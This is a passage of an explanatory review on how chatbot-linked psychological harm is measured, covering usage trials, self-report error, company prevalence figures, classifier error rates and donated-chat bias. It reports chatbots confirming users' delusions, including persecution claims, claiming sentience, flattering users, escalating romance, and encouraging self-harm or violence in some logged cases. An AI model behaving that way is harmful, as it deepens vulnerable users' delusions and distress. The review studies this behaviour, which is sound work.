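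A separate paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which includes preoccupation and withdrawal symptoms.

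The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice did slightly better on several measures than people who used text for the same length of time. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. However, people who chose to use the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users' socialising fell significantly, and their dependence and problematic use rose significantly.

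"Heavy" use here means heavy relative to the other participants. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest individual average was 28 minutes. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT less than the users of Service A, so the results cannot show whether risk jumps above two hours. The logs did not record time directly, so the researchers estimated it from the gaps between messages. They counted each gap of up to a minute in full and any longer gap as 15 seconds. A check against voice recordings showed that this method tends to underestimate use.

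The trial has other limits. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the small average falls in loneliness and socialising came from ChatGPT or from the time of year. More than 60% of recruits did not complete it, and four weeks may be too short for lasting changes. The trial first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, when ChatGPT could already have affected both. Phang and colleagues recommend that future research focus on people whose use is far above average, because their difficulties don't show up in platform-wide averages. Outsiders would need the provider's help to find such people.

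### Why people's own estimates are a poor substitute

Researchers without logs usually ask people how much they use a product. In a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 106 comparisons between what people reported and what their devices recorded. The pooled correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reported use therefore accounts for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38 squared). Questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less well.

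Random errors in self-reported use make a real dose-response relationship look weaker. A true correlation of 0.20 between use and loneliness would shrink to about 0.08 (0.20 × 0.38), and a study would need roughly seven times as many participants to detect it. Errors that are not random can be worse. If unhappy people are more likely to feel that they spend too long on their phones and so give higher estimates, a survey will show a link between heavy use and unhappiness even if unhappy people's logged use is the same as everyone else's.

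Those comparisons covered digital media in general. A newer study, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), compared people's reports of their own chatbot use with conversation histories they donated. It measured the kind of use rather than the hours. Only 12 of 52 participants correctly named their most frequent type of use. They were especially likely to overlook "oracle" use, which means asking the chatbot subjective questions about their own lives. In 49% of cases where an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, it was missing from their report or near the bottom, compared with 19% for other roles. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but surveys may well undercount the personal conversations that matter most for psychological harm.

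A November 2026 trial shows how this affects research on dose. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced this by blocking more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ), but their general emotional state did not change significantly.

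In the trial, the benefit of stopping AI use did not depend on how much time people said they spent on it each day, although the heaviest users should have benefited most if more use does more harm. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. This might mean that years of habit matter more than minutes per day. It might also mean that people can remember roughly when they opened an account but cannot estimate their daily minutes, in which case the trial would have missed a real dose-response relationship. The very heaviest users may also be missing from the trial, since it admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

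At a follow-up two weeks later, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the difference in logged time was small and not statistically significant. The records covered only ChatGPT, so some people may have cut down on other assistants, and the logged estimates were imprecise. Still, a study using only the questionnaire would have concluded that two weeks without AI changes people's habits, which the usage records don't confirm.

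### Whether distress or heavy use comes first

Accurate logs would not rule out reverse causation, in which people spend hours with a chatbot because they are already lonely. This can produce a convincing dose-response curve even when the chatbot does no harm.

Research by OpenAI and MIT shows how usage data can mislead. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversation choose voice, whereas an analyst with only the usage data might conclude that voice makes people emotional.

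They also examined reverse causation in the trial. People who socialised less at the start did use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09. Time spent on ChatGPT correlated more strongly with the change in socialising over the month, at −0.217. Initial isolation can't easily explain that result, because people who started with little social contact tended, if anything, to socialise slightly more by the end. Events during the month could still explain it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have stopped going out and talked to ChatGPT instead, and a questionnaire at the start could not have recorded that.

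People randomly assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned to text. The revised results show no significant difference in how the two groups fared, which is some evidence that time on the chatbot is not harmful in itself. But about two extra minutes a day is a weak test, and the voice may have had benefits that cancelled out any harm.

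Longer studies have not settled whether chatbot use increases loneliness or loneliness increases chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, with no significant effect in the other direction. Both effects could be real and reinforce each other. However, the analyses were exploratory and, as PsyPost pointed out, all the measures were self-reported. *Living with AI Companions*, a year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), found no direct link between earlier use and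 later well-being.

A provider's account histories could cover the months between surveys and show whether a user's hours rose before or after the first sign of distress. Researchers could also compare each person's heavy weeks with their light weeks, which would rule out explanations based on stable traits such as shyness or a family history of illness. If distress usually appeared in the first few conversations and heavy use came later, the case that heavy use causes the distress would be much weaker.

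A log reveals less about cause when heavy use comes before the signs of distress than when it comes after them. A person entering a manic episode often sleeps very little, and might chat through the night for a week before typing anything that a classifier would flag. The log would show heavy use followed by signs of mania, even though the mania caused both. More use also gives a classifier more text to search, so someone whose distress never changed is more likely to be flagged in a week of long conversations. The first sign of distress in a log may also come months after the distress began.

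Separating these explanations requires a change in use that does not depend on how the user feels. By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. If a provider gave such reminders to a random half of its heavy users and the reminders led them to cut down, reverse causation could not explain any later difference in distress between the halves. The provider would need to measure distress with a questionnaire as well as a classifier, because people who chat less also give the classifier less to flag. Consent is a harder problem, because Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to take part, and the people most attached to a chatbot may be the least willing to join a study meant to reduce their use.

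## What have AI companies published, and can it be checked?

OpenAI published what is still the best-known estimate of distress among chatbot users on 27 October 2025, in a post about safety improvements to ChatGPT. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

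OpenAI called these figures the result of an initial analysis, said that small differences in method could change them significantly, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Its definitions also leave room for interpretation. "Attachment" covers signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, which a classifier has to infer from the person's conversations with the chatbot alone. The company's internal guide to mental health conversations includes milder signals such as isolated delusions, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it distinguishes these from emergencies.

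More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, mostly by writing and grading the chatbot's replies. When several of them graded the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI reports no similar test of whether the users its classifiers flagged were in distress, although its estimates of the percentage of users in distress depend on those classifiers being accurate.

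### Why a rare condition is hard to count

Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

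| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| All users | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 39% of the people it flags are true cases. It wrongly flags only one in a thousand unaffected users, but there are more than 1,400 unaffected users for every affected one. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce OpenAI's figure even if no user showed any signs.

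Epidemiologists correct for such errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example above, this gives (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.07%, as it should. OpenAI has disclosed neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its classifiers. It also hasn't said whether 0.07% is the raw share of users they flagged or a figure that its staff had already corrected. If it is the raw share, the true number of affected users could be any of the following:

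| Specificity | Affected users if sensitivity is 90% | Affected users if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 620,000 | 1.1 million |
| 99.99% | 530,000 | 960,000 |
| 99.95% | 180,000 | 320,000 |
| 99.93% | 0 | 0 |

A raw figure of 0.07% implies that the classifier wrongly flags no more than 0.07% of users, because a specificity below 99.93% would make the corrected estimate negative. Even with so few false positives, the true number of affected users could be anywhere from zero to more than a million. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

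OpenAI reported flags for psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users. Comparing these figures offers a weak check on whether the flags are mistakes. Mistakes scattered evenly over messages would affect about 0.07% of users only if the average user sent seven messages a week. If users send many more than that, scattered mistakes would affect a larger share of them than OpenAI reported, so the flags must be concentrated in fewer people. But mistakes can be concentrated too, since a single novelist may trigger the classifier fifty times in a week.

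A provider could narrow the range without releasing any conversations. Clinicians could read a few hundred flagged conversations and report the classifier's precision, which is the share it flagged correctly. The true share of affected users is then the flagged share multiplied by the precision and divided by the sensitivity.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among all the unflagged users. In the example, someone who read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would on average find less than one of the 70 missed cases. A better method is to run a second, less strict classifier and have clinicians concentrate on the users that only it flags. Even then, only interviews could show how many flagged users have a psychotic illness.

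### OpenAI's figures since October 2025

Unlike the October percentages, which count users in distress, the further mental health numbers in OpenAI's later publications count unsafe replies from the chatbot.

The first came two weeks after the October post. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes early results from live tests in which some users received the new models and others the old ones. (A system card is the safety document a company publishes with a new model.) On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence, while GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do slightly worse than the version it replaced, with low confidence. OpenAI gave only the direction of each change, explaining that the error bars were wide because unsafe replies are rare and the tests were small.

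In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave estimates of how often the model's replies would break company policy. Staff took recent conversations with the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, replaced the chatbot's last reply with one written by the new model, and had software label the result. They estimated that 2.7 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 would break the mental health policy, compared with 5.4 for GPT-5.2. The rate fell from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000 for emotional reliance, and from 3.6 to 2.7 for self-harm. OpenAI expects the real rates to be lower because these estimates exclude the other safeguards that ChatGPT adds on top of the model.

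OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, repeated the exercise and predicted that unsafe mental health replies would fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02%, or 20 per 100,000, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. That is seven times the rate in the system card from four months earlier, but ChatGPT probably did not become seven times worse. OpenAI had changed its method so much that it could not compare its new figures for GPT-5.5 with those it had published when that model came out.

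The July figures are also hard to reconcile with those from October. If both were right and used the same definitions, ChatGPT would give twice as many unsafe mental health replies (0.02%) as it receives messages with signs of psychosis or mania (0.01%). Most likely the mental health policy covers much more than psychosis and mania, or the software that labels replies makes many mistakes. OpenAI says these labels may have limited precision, especially for rare behaviour.

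The sample also has gaps. OpenAI analysed only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and people who confide suicidal thoughts may be more likely than average to refuse. It also excluded multimodal conversations, which involve more than text. If that rule covers spoken conversations, the sample lacks the kind in which OpenAI's earlier research found the most emotional cues. OpenAI tested each category of unsafe reply separately and counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It found two significant changes across about ten categories, where about one would be expected by chance.

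The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is still more trustworthy than either model's rate alone. Both models responded to the same kind of conversations, and the same software graded their responses, so many errors should affect both equally. OpenAI also tested the method by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's actual behavior. The simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare categories.

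Counting unsafe replies makes sense for a provider, which controls what its chatbot writes but not who is ill. However, OpenAI's rate of 2.7 per 100,000 is a share of all replies, including those about recipes and code. It could mean that the chatbot fails one distressed user in a hundred or one in three. To distinguish these, OpenAI would have to publish the share of unsafe replies among those it gives to people who show signs of distress.

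OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, adds tests of how the model treats users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The new model scored better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI built the tests from some of the hardest examples it could find, and it warns against treating the scores as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

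### Anthropic's two studies

Anthropic has published larger samples and much more about its methods, but it counts conversations rather than users.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025. The researchers used Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing them to staff, with a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the classifier. They removed requests for written content, such as stories or blog posts, and then looked for "affective" conversations, in which people talk to Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. These made up 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

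These figures show what people use Claude for, much like the OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations that Wei cited to Congress. Readers can learn little about harm from them. Anthropic did not examine delusions or extreme use, and it describes delusions as a critical area for separate study. It found that people's language became slightly more positive during a conversation, which it considered reassuring. But as it acknowledges, people often begin by describing a problem, so their later messages may sound happier whether or not they feel better.

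Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports a test of the classifier in which three people labelled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share. Claude's labels for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. That is respectable for a category with unclear boundaries, but the agreement rate doesn't show the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, the shares of affective and other conversations it labels correctly. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of other conversations as affective, about a third of the 2.9% counted as affective would be mistakes.

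The appendix also reports that users in the sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations of any affective type, so a few heavy users did not drive the results. Anthropic points out that this does not mean heavy users are rare. If the sample was a small fraction of all conversations, even someone who talked to Claude every night might appear in it only once or twice.

Seven months later, Anthropic published a study on the subject it had left out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort what the user believes, values or does. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

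The model classified 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300 by Anthropic's own summary, as having severe potential for distorting reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or presented fabricated information as fact. In some of these conversations, Claude told users over dozens of messages that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had come to believe something false and acted on it. They regard this as a lower bound, since someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

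Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier more openly than OpenAI did, but on very few conversations. One person rated 50 of them on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers had included many severe cases because 50 random conversations would probably have contained none. Even if the model had made no mistakes, a test of 50 conversations could only show that its error rate was probably below 6%, which is almost eighty times the rate it was supposed to measure.

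An error of one level can also change the headline figure substantially, because that figure counts only severe cases. The researchers analysed about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. About 1,140 of these, or 0.076% of the full sample, were rated severe, and roughly 6,060 were rated moderate. If the model had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the severe ratings would be mistakes. Other errors lower the figure. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The published tests don't show which effect is larger, and Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their figures as precise estimates.

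The rate also varies widely by kind of use. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If the number of software development conversations with Claude doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate could fall by as much as 29%, even though there would be no fewer conversations with disempowerment potential.

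Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study trends the researchers instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, and the kind of people who rate conversations may have changed. As models make fewer basic errors, for example, fewer people have a reason to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

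### Whether any two figures can be compared

The table sets out what each company disclosed with its figures.

| Publication | Unit | What counts as a case | Period | Error rates | Age breakdown | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users and messages | Signs of distress or attachment in the user | One week, dates not given | None | None | None for users |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Replies | Undesired reply | Live test before launch | "Wide error bars" | None | Better or worse than the previous model |
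| OpenAI, GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Replies | Reply that breaks policy | Recent use, dates not given | None for the labels | None | Compared with GPT-5.2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Replies | Reply that breaks policy | Past use, dates not given | Simulation error of about 1.2 times, none for the labels | None | Compared with GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Conversations | Emotional or psychological purpose | 6–18 April 2025 | 84.3% agreement on 100 conversations | None, adults only | None |
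| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Conversations | Risk of distorted beliefs, values or actions | 12–19 December 2025 | 74% exact agreement on 50 conversations, filter misses about 12% | None | Rising in rated conversations |

The only safe comparisons are between two models in the same OpenAI system card. OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things and are close only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, however well the chatbot replied. Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which the chatbot endorsed something false, whether or not the user was ill.

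Even two figures from the same company may not be comparable. According to an article from the University of Michigan, a later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations found that about 6% asked for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship. The 2.9% from April 2025 was the share of emotional conversations, and a question about a job offer need not be emotional, so the two figures don't show that people were confiding in Claude twice as often. The article also converts the 6% into "tens of thousands of people", but Anthropic counted conversations, and one person may have had several.

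None of the six publications gives rates for teenagers, the group that most worries legislators. Anthropic restricts Claude.ai to adults, but the summaries in *Who's in Charge?* describe some users as minors who disclosed abuse or self-harm. Anthropic would therefore have had trouble breaking down rates by age from its account records alone.

Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions they gave their classifier so that other companies could apply them to their own conversations. If OpenAI ran them on ChatGPT conversations, the public would have two figures with the same unit and definition for the first time. Outsiders can also use the instructions on any conversations they already hold, and can debate whether the definitions make sense. But they can't repeat the analysis on the original 1.5 million conversations, so they can't verify the published result.

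Smaller companies also have data. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations about mental health. Four of the six researchers work for the company Slingshot AI and two for universities. They argue that the usual safety tests rely on small sets of invented conversations, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble real ones. Rates from a mental health service would not apply to a general chatbot, where most people ask about other things.

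### What companies gain and lose by publishing

The reaction to OpenAI's October post shows why other companies might hesitate to publish similar figures. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* opened with millions of people whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The Australian Psychological Society reported the numbers alongside a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, twice the number that OpenAI's 0.15% supports. The higher number comes from adding users with signs of suicidal planning to those with signs of emotional attachment. Futurism also presented the figures as measuring crises that follow when a chatbot endorses people's delusions, but OpenAI had counted signs of distress regardless of how the chatbot replied.

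A provider that never runs such an analysis gives journalists no percentage to multiply by its number of users, and gives a plaintiff's lawyer no document to prove that it knew about the harm. More careful measurement also makes a provider look worse. If a company improved its classifier's sensitivity from 50% to 90%, it would find almost twice as many true cases and look almost twice as dangerous, even though its users were no worse off.

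Still, both companies have published results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI disclosed that the version of GPT-5 it released in August 2025 behaved as intended in only 27% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, and that GPT-5.1 Instant may have been a step backwards on emotional reliance. Sharma and colleagues reported that disempowerment potential was rising and that users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They also tested the kind of system Anthropic uses to reward good replies in training, and found that it did not reliably discourage disempowering ones.

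Neither company, therefore, is likely to have made its numbers up. Incentives are more likely to affect which questions a company asks and when it publishes the answers. OpenAI disclosed the 27% in the same sentence as its updated model's score of 92%, and it published its estimate of users in distress in a post about how much safer ChatGPT had become. Such a post gives a number when the company has an improvement to announce. A regulator or a parent also needs the next month's number, measured in the same way, even if there is no improvement.

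## What can researchers learn from donated chats, surveys and court records?

Researchers who cannot see a provider's records can study chatbot use by asking users to export and share their own chats, a practice called data donation. They can also survey the public, read court filings and test chatbots with invented users. Each method provides only part of the data needed to calculate a rate of psychological harm.

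| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Intensity of use | Text | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats from people who report harm | Yes | No | Yes, for those people | Yes | Misses people who don't recognise the harm or won't discuss it |
| Written reports of harm | Yes | No | Rough | No | Favours severe cases and people in touch with a support group |
| Chats donated by ordinary users | Few cases | Donors only | Yes, usually for one product | Yes | Favours paid online workers who are willing to share |
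| Public chat collections | Signs of distress only | Conversations, not people | Poor | Yes | Favours people who accept being recorded |
| National surveys | What people recall and admit | Yes | Rough | No | Misses people too unwell to answer |
| Court records | One case at a time | No | Yes, for one person | Excerpts | Favours deaths, saved chats and families who sue |
| Simulated users | None | None | None | Invented | Depends on which cases inspired the simulation |

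### How donation distorts a percentage

Imagine a chatbot with 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 (1%) have come to harm. Researchers ask everyone to donate their chats. One in ten of the harmed users agrees, but only one in fifty of the others:

harmed donors: 1,000 × 10% = 100

other donors: 99,000 × 2% = 1,980

apparent share harmed: 100 ÷ 2,080 = 4.8%

Harm looks almost five times as common as it is. A larger sample would not help, because with a million users both groups of donors would be ten times as large and the share would still be 4.8%. In general, if the true share is p and harmed users are r times as likely to donate:

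apparent share = r × p ÷ (r × p + 1 − p)

Donated chats can also understate harm, because harmed users may be ashamed of their chats, have deleted them, or be in hospital. If they are only a fifth as likely to donate as other users, a true share of 1% appears as 0.2%. A researcher who finds that 4.8% of donors were harmed can't tell whether the true share is 1% or 20% without knowing how much more or less likely harmed users are to donate.

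To estimate r, researchers need information about people who did not donate. They can ask all participants about their mental health before requesting their chats, then compare donors with refusers. A provider could also run a classifier on all its users' chats and publish the share of users it flags. If the same classifier flagged 1% of all users and 4.8% of donors, r would be about five, at least for whatever the classifier detects. Published user counts by age, country and hours of use would let researchers reweight their donors to match the whole user base. But reweighting by hours corrects the bias only if harmed people donate more because they are heavy users, rather than because they were harmed.

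This bias can distort comparisons between groups less than it distorts estimates of how common harm is. Suppose that half of harmed users and a tenth of other users are heavy users. If the decision to donate depends only on harm, the donors will show the same proportions, with heavy users making up 50 out of 100 harmed donors and 198 out of 1,980 others. Researchers would correctly conclude that heavy use is five times as common among harmed users, without knowing how common harm is. They would be wrong if harmed heavy users were especially likely to donate.

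### People who say a chatbot harmed them

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited volunteers through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. The Human Line Project passed on more logs after removing identifying details, and journalists referred some participants. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. One of the 19 users had died by suicide. The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, which is why all 19 users appeared delusional.

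The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a user or a chatbot might do in a single message. The codes cover flattery, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, users' mental health, and talk of suicide or violence. A language model then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its chance-corrected agreement with people (0.57) was close to their agreement with each other (0.61). But agreement varied by code, and for chatbots misrepresenting their own abilities it was only 0.08, barely better than chance.

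Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, but researchers can't tell from the logs whether romance keeps people talking or whether people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to turn romantic.

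Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives 17%. Because the researchers checked only flagged messages, they don't know how many the model missed.

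Two research teams could also count different numbers of suicidal users in the same chats because they define suicidal thoughts differently. Moore and colleagues give "I don't want to be here anymore. I feel too sad" as an example of suicidal thoughts. Under the coding rules that Stamatis and colleagues used for their 20,000 mental health conversations, a very similar sentence counts as ordinary distress if the person expresses no wish to die.

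The larger gap is that there is no comparison group. Chatbots flatter many people who never become delusional, and without those people's logs nobody can say whether the 19 users received unusual replies. The researchers have published their coding tool, so others could run it on ordinary users' chats.

They also ask AI companies to share anonymised "adverse event" data, similar to the reports that drug regulators collect, with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They want the data to include borderline cases, where someone's use looked worrying but nobody reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. Such data would give researchers many more cases and something to compare them with, but not the denominator needed to calculate how common harm is.

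*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) used no chat logs but covered almost ten times as many cases. The researchers analysed forms submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and answers with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others who knew them. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the reports.

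Pairs of clinical raters judged that 102 of the 185 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Across all the reports, 57% described social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% the loss of a job. Four reports described a death by suicide. Only eight mentioned recovery, while 30 described continuing symptoms. It was difficult to judge from a short account whether someone was deluded, and the raters initially agreed in 71% of cases.

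Of the reports people wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis from before the episode, compared with 9% of the reports by others. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure of 32% is probably too low. This omission matters because an earlier illness is one of the main alternative explanations for a delusion.

In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. They add that growing use could also explain the cluster, which monthly user counts would help test. Another reason may be that the form opened in August, when harm from the preceding months was fresh in people's minds. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and warn against inferring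 prevalence from them.

Adding the 19 cases to the 185 could count some people twice, since both teams drew on the Human Line Project. The project's chief executive co-wrote the larger study. OpenAI gave money to the smaller study's team and has funded other research by two of the larger study's authors.

### Character.AI users who shared their chats

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, recruited users of a product instead of people who reported harm. Through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, they found American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. A total of 1,131 people completed the survey for $4. For another $20, 237 of them also donated chats, which came to 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. (An earlier version of the paper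 counted 244 donors and 4,363 sessions.)

Estimates of how many people use Character.AI for companionship varied about eightfold across three measures, each of which a researcher could defend. In the survey, 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

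People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than others whose use was equally intense. This held for all three measures of companionship use, with coefficients of −0.48 for the stated main reason, −0.32 for the descriptions and −0.27 for the donated chats. On the first measure, the link was also stronger among people who used chatbots more intensely or confided in them more. The other two measures did not clearly confirm those patterns.

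More intense use in general went with higher well-being, but this may not mean that heavy use is harmless, because the intensity scale covered more than time. It included questions about whether people were proud to use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them, and contented users may be more likely to say yes. The positive link disappeared in the analysis based on donated chats.

The study measured use and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which affects the other. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they might have been unhappier anyway. Stanford HAI's headline for the research, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore suggests more than the data can support.

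Because the researchers had surveyed everyone before asking for chats, they could measure the donation bias. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, reports that donors had lower well-being than non-donors and confided more in chatbots. Other things being equal, each one-point drop in well-being raised the odds of donating by about a fifth, so someone three points lower had about 1.8 times the odds. This bias is much weaker than the fivefold difference in the example above, although low well-being is far milder than a delusion. Donors also used chatbots less intensely, according to the regression results, though one sentence in the supplement states the opposite.

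The researchers tried to correct for this bias by estimating each person's chance of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and length of time on Character.AI. They left out well-being, self-disclosure and intensity, although their own comparison had shown that all three predict donation, so the correction is probably incomplete. Donors could also choose which conversations to share, and adjusting for differences between people cannot recover the conversations they withheld.

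Role-play is another problem, because a user who writes about murder may be telling a story. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and a similar app, Replika, and kept 145 after excluding very short chats and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. A rate of harm based on all 553 could be very different from one based on the 145.

### Complete histories and public collections

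ChatGPT lets users export their whole history, which makes it harder for them to share only the flattering parts. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected histories from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Each person also completed a standard depression questionnaire, and 195 scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms.

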